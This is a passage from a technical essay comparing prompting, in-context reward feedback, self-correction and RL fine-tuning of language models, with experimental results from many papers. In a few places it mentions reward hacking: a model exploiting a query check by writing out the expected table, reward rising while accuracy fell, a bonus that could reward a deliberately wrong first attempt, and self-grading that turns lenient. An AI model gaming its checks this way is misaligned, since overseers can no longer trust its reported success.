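But the definition is too broad to support this argument. Sutton and Barto distinguish the RL problem from RL methods, and they count any method well suited to solving the problem as an RL method. If choosing answers that people prefer is an RL problem, and DPO solves it well, then DPO is an RL method by their definition. To exclude it, we would have to require that RL methods use trial and error.

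### One task, three right choices

The practical argument doesn't depend on settling the definition. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting a model by six properties: what changes, the goal, the data needed, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects and the type of model. Two methods can share one of these properties and differ in the rest.

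Suppose a company wants a model to turn employees' questions into database queries. The model writes sound queries but guesses the names of the tables. The company should list the tables in the prompt, which takes perhaps an hour and can be undone by deleting the text. Yichuan Wang (2026), in *Rethinking RL as a Service and the Position of RL Infrastructure*, thinks prompts, document retrieval and specialised software around a frontier model still give most business users the best return.

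Now suppose the company has its own query language, a manual in the prompt hasn't helped, and none of 1,000 queries sampled from the model runs. RL has no working query to reward here, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that it might raise a success rate from 10% to 80%. If staff have written 2,000 queries, SFT on those is the obvious choice, but the model may lose some of its other skills.

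After SFT, the model gets 10% of the hard queries right, and a program can compare each query's output with a known answer. A group of eight samples now contains at least one success 57% of the time, so RL has successes to reinforce. RL needs many samples, and it can fail if the model learns to exploit the check. For example, the model might write out the expected table rather than compute it from the data. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

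The choice can also have legal consequences. Afdideh and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, a company that fine-tunes another firm's model may, depending on the context, take on obligations like those of the model's provider. If the company records only that it "applied RL", nobody can tell from the record whether it changed a prompt or the weights.

Calling all three methods reinforcement learning therefore gives little guidance on how to use them. The label may still be accurate, because methods with the same objective can differ in the resources they need and in how they fail.

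### When a wider definition is worth having

Those who unify the methods can reply that scientists often widen a definition, and are right to do so when the wider one predicts something. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) applies this approach to prompting. Its method puts a model's earlier attempts in the context with numerical scores and brief instructions, without changing the weights. If this is RL, the scores should rise as attempts accumulate, the model should both explore new answers and reuse good ones, and performance should drop if the context is short or the rewards are missing. The paper reports all of these effects. The method also beat two self-revision methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, on tasks including number puzzles, creative writing and competition mathematics.

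This is a good reason to extend the term to prompts that contain scored attempts, but not to a bare "Think step by step". The results also fit the inference view, because a model that treats scored attempts as evidence about the task should do better with more of them and worse without the scores.

The four views do make different predictions on the following questions:

- **Does a false reward remove the gain?** It should if RL is the common mechanism, but perhaps not if training mainly brings out a habit from pretraining.
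- **Does self-criticism help without outside feedback?** The inference view allows it to, whereas a view that traces improvement to reward gives little reason to expect it.
- **Can prompts and extra sampling recover the gains from RL?** The inference and late-adjustment views predict that they can recover much of them.
- **Can RL solve problems that were practically out of the base model's reach?** Betker's version of the RL view suggests that it can, and the late-adjustment view that it rarely does so alone.
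- **Do fresh samples beat fixed preference pairs?** The RL view predicts an advantage, while the inference view predicts none if both methods reach the same target.
- **Can imitation alone move a prompt's effect into the weights?** The imitation view predicts that it can, with no reward at any stage.

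## Does the reward cause the improvement?

If an improvement depends on a reward, it should weaken or reverse when an experimenter replaces the reward with a false one. This test works for both prompting and training, so researchers can use it to compare the two directly.

In what researchers call in-context reinforcement learning, a program adds the model's earlier attempts at a task to the prompt, each with its reward, and asks the model to try again. The prompt has to contain rewards, so "Think step by step" alone does not qualify. The Youtu-Agent Team's library of advice was a similar but more elaborate method, and it lost most of its benefit when the model practised without the correct answers.

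### The case for RL in the prompt

*Reward Is Enough* applies in-context RL to tasks such as the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. A separate call to the same model scored each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certain). The prompt alternated between instructions to try something unlike all the earlier attempts and instructions to get a higher reward.

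The model solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 attempts. Independent sampling solved 49%, even with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, and two methods that feed back written criticism solved 44% and 47%. In ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments scored out of 100, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88, compared with 83 for the better criticism method and 75 for best-of-n. But on AIME problems, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode scored 80.0% with this method and 83.3% with self-criticism.

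Performance dropped when the program set every reward to zero, but this change labeled every attempt a failure as well as withholding information. Asking for a different answer each time, without scores, did much worse than the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Neither variant gave the model plausible but wrong scores.

In another test, GPT-4.1 mini was given the titles of 30 papers and had to write their abstracts, which it could not have known because the papers were published after its training data ended. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt contained. Over 200 rounds the score rose to 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and the criticism methods levelled off at 0.45 and 0.46. A longer attempt can match more words, so the model may have gained partly by writing more, though the reward could itself have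 led it to do so.

### How attention could act on a score

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, show how a model could in principle carry out something like a policy-gradient step while reading its prompt. Their argument concerns attention, which a language model uses to combine information from earlier text. Attention gives each earlier item a weight and adds up the weighted contents. They choose the network's internal numbers so that the weight of each past attempt is its score.

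Let yᵢ be the vector that represents attempt i, rᵢ its score and N the number of attempts. Let h be the internal state from which the model computes its output probabilities. Attention then changes h to

h + (η/N) Σ rᵢ yᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. The state moves towards each attempt in proportion to its score.

A REINFORCE step applied to h, rather than to the weights, looks similar. Suppose the probability of output y is proportional to exp(h · Wy), where the matrix W connects internal states to outputs. The direction that makes attempt i more likely is W(yᵢ − ȳ), where ȳ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities. If r̄ is the average score, the step is

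(η/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) W(yᵢ − ȳ) = (η/N) W Σ (rᵢ − r̄) yᵢ

The ȳ terms cancel because the centred scores, rᵢ − r̄, add up to zero. If W leaves vectors unchanged and the prompt contains centred scores, this is exactly the attention update.

These conditions are restrictive. The proof also assumes a single layer and a simplified, linear form of attention, and the models in the experiments receive raw scores such as 61 and 78. In real models, attention weights are positive and add up to one, so even a failed attempt pulls the model's state towards it. Suppose the prompt contains the answer 1,251 with a score of 1 and the answer 556 with a score of 0. In linear attention, centred scores of +0.5 and −0.5 move the state towards 1,251 and away from 556. Ordinary attention, at a temperature of 1, gives the two answers weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the state moves towards both. Kaneko and Baldwin therefore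 claim an analogy with the policy gradient, not that trained models contain this exact construction.

Kaneko and Baldwin then looked for similar behaviour in five open models that were rewriting prompts for DROP, a reading test, and for GSM8K. For each case they sampled eight outputs, showed them to the model with their scores, and measured how much each output's log-probability changed. The rank correlation between score and change was 0.49 to 0.71 on DROP and 0.52 to 0.74 on GSM8K. With shuffled scores it was between −0.03 and 0.03. They also took one real REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. This changed the log-probabilities in broadly the same direction as the prompt had, with a cosine similarity above 0.45 in every case (1 means identical directions, and 0 means no relation).

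Two further experiments come closer to establishing a cause. Some attention heads, the separate units that compute attention, followed the scores closely. Halving their output weakened the correlation by 31% to 42%, while halving the output of randomly chosen heads weakened it by at most 4%. On DROP, which scores answers from 0 to 1, ten rounds of attempts raised the average score by 0.19 when the prompt included the scores and by 0.02 when it didn't.

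### When the scores are false

Kwon, Koh and colleagues ran a fuller version of the test in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), with true, flipped, random and missing rewards. Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 10 attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. For the programming tasks, the true reward was the share of tests that a program passed, so a program that passed 90% of its tests had a flipped reward of 0.1.

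With true rewards, the model did better than it did without any memory of earlier attempts. But it also did better with flipped rewards, and those results were closer to the results with true rewards than to the results without memory. Random and missing rewards worked about as well as true ones. The table gives the differences in final score, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Benchmark | True minus random rewards | True minus no rewards |
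|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (0 to 1) | +0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | +0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |
| MBPP+ (0 to 1) | +0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | +0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| ScienceWorld (about 80 points) | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | +1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |

All six intervals include zero, but they don't all rule out a useful effect. On HumanEval+, true rewards could add as much as 0.13 to the pass rate.

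In this set-up, different rewards can lead to different attempts, and so to different memories. To prevent this, Kwon and colleagues gave six models the same five earlier attempts under every kind of reward. Of 360 task-model pairs, 213 showed no improvement over working without memory. Another 133 improved but did at least as well with flipped or random rewards, and only 14 did best with the true rewards.

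The figure of 14 is suspiciously low. If the kind of reward made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would come first by luck in at least a third (49) of the 147 pairs that improved. Ties were therefore probably common, perhaps because many programs passed all their tests whatever the rewards. The classification counts a tie as improvement that didn't depend on the reward. When memory accumulated over many rounds, half of the improvements on MBPP+ did depend on the reward.

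Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B copied an attempt from its prompt:

| Contents of the prompt | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with a short written thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Showing the model the worst attempt without a reward made it more likely to repeat that attempt, as the arithmetic for ordinary attention would suggest. The attempt's log-probability rose by 0.416 per token, and attaching a reward changed this increase by at most 0.058. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the reward has about 14% of the effect of the attempt itself.

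That percentage, however, depends on comparing a reward with no reward. Switching the worst attempt's reward from true to flipped changed the attempt's log-probability by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. For the best attempt, adding the true reward increased copying by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points from showing the attempt. The preference for good attempts became much stronger when the model could write a short thought first. Kwon and colleagues did not combine the written thought with flipped rewards, so the model may have recognised the better program from its code rather than from its reward.

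The content of the attempts also mattered surprisingly little. Programs with shuffled lines, most of which would not run, were about as useful in the prompt as the originals (average rewards of 0.251 and 0.245 on MBPP). Replacing them with attempts at a different task cut the average to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding by Min and colleagues that worked examples help even with wrong labels, and argue that in-context RL is a kind of in-context learning. This fits the inference view reasonably well, since the attempts would be evidence about what sort of output the task calls for.

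Two side experiments suggest that the reward does contribute. In ScienceWorld, when words such as "failure" and "partial success" replaced the numbers, the model did noticeably worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. On the programming tasks, it did better with a memory of the highest-scoring attempts than with a memory of the lowest-scoring ones. There, a program uses the reward to choose which attempts the model sees, so the model can benefit without reading the scores.

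### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the results on probabilities are compatible, because a rank correlation ignores the size of an effect. If three examples with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 gain 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 in log-probability, the rank correlation between score and gain is 1, even though almost all of the gain comes from showing the examples, whatever their scores. Kwon and colleagues also found that rewards shift probabilities in the direction RL predicts, but only slightly.

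In Kaneko and Baldwin's test, the worst attempt gained more log-probability than the best, even with true rewards (0.360 against 0.173), though a positive correlation would lead us to expect the opposite. The order of the examples may be part of the reason. Kaneko and Baldwin listed theirs from lowest score to highest, and Kwon and colleagues found that moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the copying rate from 3.0% to over 13%.

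The shuffled scores don't clearly rule this out, because Kaneko and Baldwin don't make clear which scores they correlated with the changes. If they used the original scores, a correlation near zero means that the changes followed the shuffled scores in the prompt. If they used the shuffled scores, it means that the changes didn't follow the scores in the prompt, and the order or quality of the examples could have produced the original result. Their comparison without scores is better evidence, because the correlation on DROP fell from 0.63 to 0.06. Order alone can't explain that if the order stayed the same.

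The results on task success conflict. Removing the scores eliminated nearly all of the gain on DROP but made no detectable difference in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues. *Reward Is Enough* also covered ScienceWorld and reports that performance dropped without rewards. Its prompts showed a reward after each action, while Kwon and colleagues gave one total per attempt, which didn't show which action earned it. Their Qwen model also normally had to output code or an action immediately, with no room to reason about the scores.

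The task may also matter. A capable model can often detect that a program is wrong, but it can't easily predict from the text of two prompts which will score 61 and which 78. Scores may therefore help mainly when the model can't evaluate its own attempts well. This would also explain the result on unseen abstracts, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

A decisive experiment would take both measurements on the same models and tasks. It would show each model the same attempts in random order, with true, flipped, random or no scores. It should include some tasks whose scores the model can't guess, and some large models with room to reason. It would then let the memory grow over many rounds of false rewards. Suppose the program falsely scores 556 as right and 1,251 as wrong. A model that does RL in its context should gradually switch to 556, while a model that only uses old attempts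 as examples should keep answering 1,251.

### False rewards in training

Training has its own version of this puzzle. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer check with progressively worse rewards. (This is Rulin Shao, not the Shao who led the work on *DeepSeekMath*.) The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in score, in percentage points |
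|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common of 64 sampled answers | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Nothing in the response (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss thus produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In other model families, Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with false rewards, and the OLMo2 models improved clearly only with correct ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed the model's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

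Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the Qwen model's use of Python code in its answers. Before RL, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 contained code, which it couldn't run, so it predicted the output instead. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from prose to code. Forcing it to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

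One OLMo2 model had the opposite problem. It wrote code in 98% of its answers and did worse with code than without. Rewarding wrong answers lowered its score, but rewarding only the wrong answers that contained no code raised it by 5.5 points. So a false reward can help or hurt depending on which habit it strengthens.

Coin-toss rewards push every response up and down equally often, so it is harder to see how they could strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO. Suppose GRPO ignores upward pushes once a token's probability is 20% above its value at sampling time, and downward pushes once it is 20% below. A token that starts at 0.1 then has a ceiling of 0.12 and a floor of 0.08. If it drifts above the ceiling, only downward pushes count, and if it drifts below the floor, only upward ones do. A token that starts at 0.9 has a floor of 0.72, but its ceiling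 would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore corrects rare tokens in both directions but common tokens only upwards, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly makes a model more certain, but warns that the model can become more certain of a poor solution.

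Other researchers suspect that the benchmark is contaminated. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to benchmark questions in Qwen's training data, which would fit the weak results on AIME 2025. Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen had been trained on the same questions with different numbers. Consistent with this, its accuracy held up when the numbers in a question changed, and it stopped using code when the story around the numbers changed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network, but it treats every question that the model gets right only after RL as leaked, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

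Neither Qwen's habit of writing code nor contamination of its training data can explain every case. Wu and colleagues found that false rewards also improved a Llama model on two sets of logic tasks, where it almost never wrote code. They propose a more general explanation, that the effect of false rewards depends on how well the model already suits the task.

Some of the improvement may not be in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on RL, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations of the same models, so RL may have taught the models little more than the expected answer format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the *Spurious Rewards* team, makes this more plausible, because it found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points,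 almost as much as training on random rewards did.

On that benchmark, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than coin-toss rewards did. But this difference probably understates their influence, because they produced a model that solved problems differently. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in prose, and after 150 steps only 237 of its 500 answers contained code. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer with code, correct rewards still helped, but rewards for the answer format stopped helping. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include a false reward as a control and test several model families. Without that control, a higher score after RL on a Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward caused the gain.

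## Does self-reflection help without outside feedback?

Feedback can also be verbal, as when a model criticises its own attempt before trying again. If the benefit depends on reward, this criticism should help little without some signal of success or failure. In several of the early results that seemed to show models improving without such a signal, something outside the model decided which attempts needed revising.

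### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, called their method "verbal reinforcement learning". It runs as a loop:

1. A language model, the actor, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a comparison with the right answer, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model takes the attempt and its score and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
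4. The program stores this reflection in a memory that usually holds the last one to three.
5. The actor tries again with the memory in its prompt, until the evaluator passes an attempt or the program gives up.

In one household task in the text game ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug, then failed to use the lamp. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have found the lamp before looking for the mug. On the next attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug there and turned on the lamp.

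In RL terms, the policy is the frozen model together with its memory, the reward is the evaluator's score, and the update is the new reflection. The update fits its RL counterpart least closely. Shinn and colleagues compare a reflection to a gradient because it gives a direction for improvement, but no formula relates the reflection's effect to the size of the reward, and they concede that the method isn't formally guaranteed to succeed.

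The reported gains were 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, 20 on HotPotQA (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles) and up to 11 on the HumanEval programming benchmark. Each task had a different evaluator. On HotPotQA, a program compared each answer with the correct one and sent back only the failures, so the agent could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Retrying alone doesn't explain the gain there, because agents that retried without reflections solved none of the questions they had initially failed. On ALFWorld, the game signalled when a task was complete, and a simple rule cut off attempts that kept repeating an action or ran past 30 steps.

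On programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. With this feedback, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP in Python. The quality of the tests probably explains the difference. Only 1.4% of the HumanEval programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP.

Shinn and colleagues also tested their method on 50 hard Rust problems, removing one part at a time. GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with the full method. It stayed at 60% with tests but no written reflection, and fell to 52% with reflection but no tests, because it kept editing programs that already worked. These results suggest that the reflection needed the tests, but the evidence is weak because 68% and 52% each differ from 60% by only four problems.

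### Feedback from the same model

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) dropped the separate evaluator. The model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it up to four times. Across seven tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average.

The gain from self-reflection varies widely between tasks. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but the share of maths problems it solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of maths cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain on maths exceeded five percentage points.

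Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested reasoning tasks with and without this kind of help. In one condition, a program used the correct label to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent after up to two rounds of revision:

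| Model and test | First answer | Labels stop the loop | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss without the labels. Even with the labels, the model contributed less than it might seem. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, a program could replace each answer marked wrong by the labels with a random guess from the options not yet tried. Two rounds of this would correct half of the errors and raise GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that reflection achieved.

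Some of Self-Refine's gains on writing tasks may come from better instructions. In one task, the model had to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt explained this requirement more fully than the first prompt did. Huang and colleagues found that self-correction with the original prompts raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, a single answer covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. The inference view easily explains this, since a clearer instruction gives the model more information to condition on, whether it comes in the first prompt or in the feedback.

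### Repaired errors and spoiled answers

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · R − a · H

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and revision repairs 30% of its errors and spoils 10% of its right answers. It repairs 12 and spoils 6, so the score rises to 66. A stronger model that starts at 90, with the same rates, repairs 3 and spoils 9, so its score falls to 84. If R is the repair rate and H is the spoil rate, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of R/(R + H), which is 75% here. A better model therefore needs to be much more careful about changing its answers.

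In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) applied this accounting to 29 open models and three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its errors and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by about one point because it had started at 89% and had few errors to correct. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its errors and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points.

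That large gain started from a score of only 17.4%, which is suspiciously low for this model on school word problems. Some of its first answers may have been incomplete or badly formatted rather than badly reasoned. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in content from changes in format and finds that format accounts for most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models with up to 12 billion weights. So a second attempt may help simply because the model puts its answer where the grading program can detect it.

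The wording of the request also affects accuracy. A comparison on BoolQ tested five instructions with 11 models, using the same first answers for each instruction. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while firmer encouragement to change the answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

Zhang also trained a small classifier, or gate, to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the gate. But on Corr2Cause, another model's gate blocked revisions that would have raised the model's score from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because some of the records don't establish that the evaluation was independent of the training. Even a gate that works depends on outside feedback, because its training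 data contain the correct labels.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

People do revise their answers successfully, so *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same two-step tasks. Each answered a question and later saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The people were non-expert crowdworkers, and the models were Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

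| Task | Relative change, five models | Relative change, people |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a film review from 1 to 10 | −29.2% to −5.1% | +17.8% |
| Match an explanation to a maths answer | −1.8% to +0.6% | +6.0% |
| Reason about the timing of events | −3.0% to +2.2% | +4.7% |

For the ratings, the change is in squared error, and a minus sign means the error grew. All five models got worse at rating reviews, while their changes on the other tasks were small, with some gains and some losses. Part of the decline in the ratings came from the prompt, which asked whether to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only after finding a specific error, the ratings still got worse, but by less.

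The models could detect some of their mistakes on the maths task, where they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Such a ratio may still not raise accuracy, because changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong one may produce another wrong answer. A model that starts at 80% accuracy and corrects a third of the wrong answers it changes must change wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones to keep its accuracy from falling. On the film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

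To separate noticing errors from fixing them, Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. With four options, guessing among the other three would correct 33.3% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers. So this feedback helped the weaker models mainly by stopping them from changing right answers to wrong ones, as it may well have done in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

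Small models gain little from self-reflection even when they can see the correct answer while reflecting. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) reports an experiment in which models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters saw their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, then wrote hints that weren't supposed to give the answer away. When the models tried again with their own hints, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average.

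Tao and colleagues' general explanation is that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information. This is partly right, because a second attempt draws on the same question and weights as the first. But a chain of thought adds no outside information either, and it often helps. The school question already contains enough information to determine the answer, 1,251, so a model that answers 556 is missing a computation, such as a sanity check, that a second pass can supply.

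This suggests that unaided reflection should work best where an answer is much easier to check than to find. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this pattern. One of its tasks was SAT, in which the model has to assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula so that every clause is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one takes only one pass through the clauses. With no outside feedback, revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems.

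The pattern was similar within BBEH, a collection of reasoning tasks, where self-correction tended to help more on tasks that two other language models had rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). In the word game Codenames, where no clue is definitely right, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret. All five models improved, by 1.2 to 7 points, but four of them started between 9.5% and 16.5%. If a question has five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts below this would improve even by changing its answers at random. The study also didn't compare revision with sampling several answers and voting, so we can't tell whether reflection was the best use of the extra computation.

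Criticism can also be too vague to prevent the next mistake. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that models improved after reflecting on an open-ended task but repeated the same type of failure in 85% of attempts. Reasoning models gained no more than the others.

### Training a model to correct itself

A frozen model that revises badly could perhaps learn to revise well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to teach this by imitation. They collected two-attempt transcripts from Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH benchmark, kept those in which the second attempt fixed an error, and trained the model on them. They also tried pairing wrong first answers with separate right ones. All figures are percentages of the same 500 test problems:

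| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on wrong-right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

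SFT failed for two reasons. First, the model learned to fix the errors in its training data, which came from an earlier version of itself, but this skill didn't carry over to its current errors. As training went on, it got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts and worse at correcting the ones it now produced. Betker's worry about models that leave the situations in their training data fits this case well. Second, the model learned to leave its answers alone, most obviously in the version that changed nothing.

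Fresh samples solve the first problem but not the second. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary RL over two attempts, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not widen. The reward didn't favour correction, because on the training problems a model can earn the same reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it as by correcting a mistake.

Their method, SCoRe, deals with this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model therefore still makes its usual mistakes and has something to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, the second attempt earns

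r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

With α at 2, for example, the reward is 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing twice and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Adding the first attempt's own reward brings the total to 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one but only 2 for two right answers, so a model could in principle gain by getting the first attempt wrong. This doesn't seem to have happened, as first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

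On maths problems, the model's second attempt was 11.2 points worse than its first before SCoRe training and 4.4 points better afterwards. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more errors. So the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone, though it still corrected some errors. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, most of the improvement came from repairing more errors. Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 15.2% of all problems after SCoRe, up from 7.9%, and the second attempt's gain over the first rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

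Each part of the method contributed to its gains. On MATH, the 4.4-point improvement between attempts fell to 2.6 without the bonus and to 2.2 without the first stage. It also fell to 2.2 when filtered imitation replaced the policy gradient in the second stage, and final accuracy dropped from 64.4% to 58.4%. This last result is a problem for the imitation view if "imitation" means SFT on filtered successes, but less so if it includes every reward-weighted update.

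SCoRe gives the model no outside feedback when it answers, but an answer checker provides feedback during training. Replacing the checker with the model's own judgement is risky. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found that a model grading its own training answers became too lenient, which inflated its rewards unless they added a stabilising step. Treating the model's majority answer as correct can work better. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), this gives nearly the same overall update as true labels when the model's errors are scattered, but it should fail when the same misconception affects many questions.

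### An image model that learned to act on its judgement

A more recent paper, *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), examined the model's internals as well as its scores. It used BAGEL, a single model that can both interpret and generate images. BAGEL drew a picture from a description, wrote down what was wrong with it, and edited it, up to three times. The researchers first trained it by SFT on 29,529 such sequences they had made with other models, and then applied RL. Each RL group consisted of 16 different sequences of criticism and editing that started from the same picture. A separate checking program rewarded a good final picture and progress along the way, and penalised damaging the picture and stopping too early. After training, BAGEL worked without this program.

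On GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects, colours, counts and positions, the results were:

| Model | First picture | Final picture | Wrong pictures repaired | Right pictures spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, forced to revise | 71 | 77 | 27.6% | 3.6% |
| After SFT | 70 | 72 | 20.6% | 6.5% |
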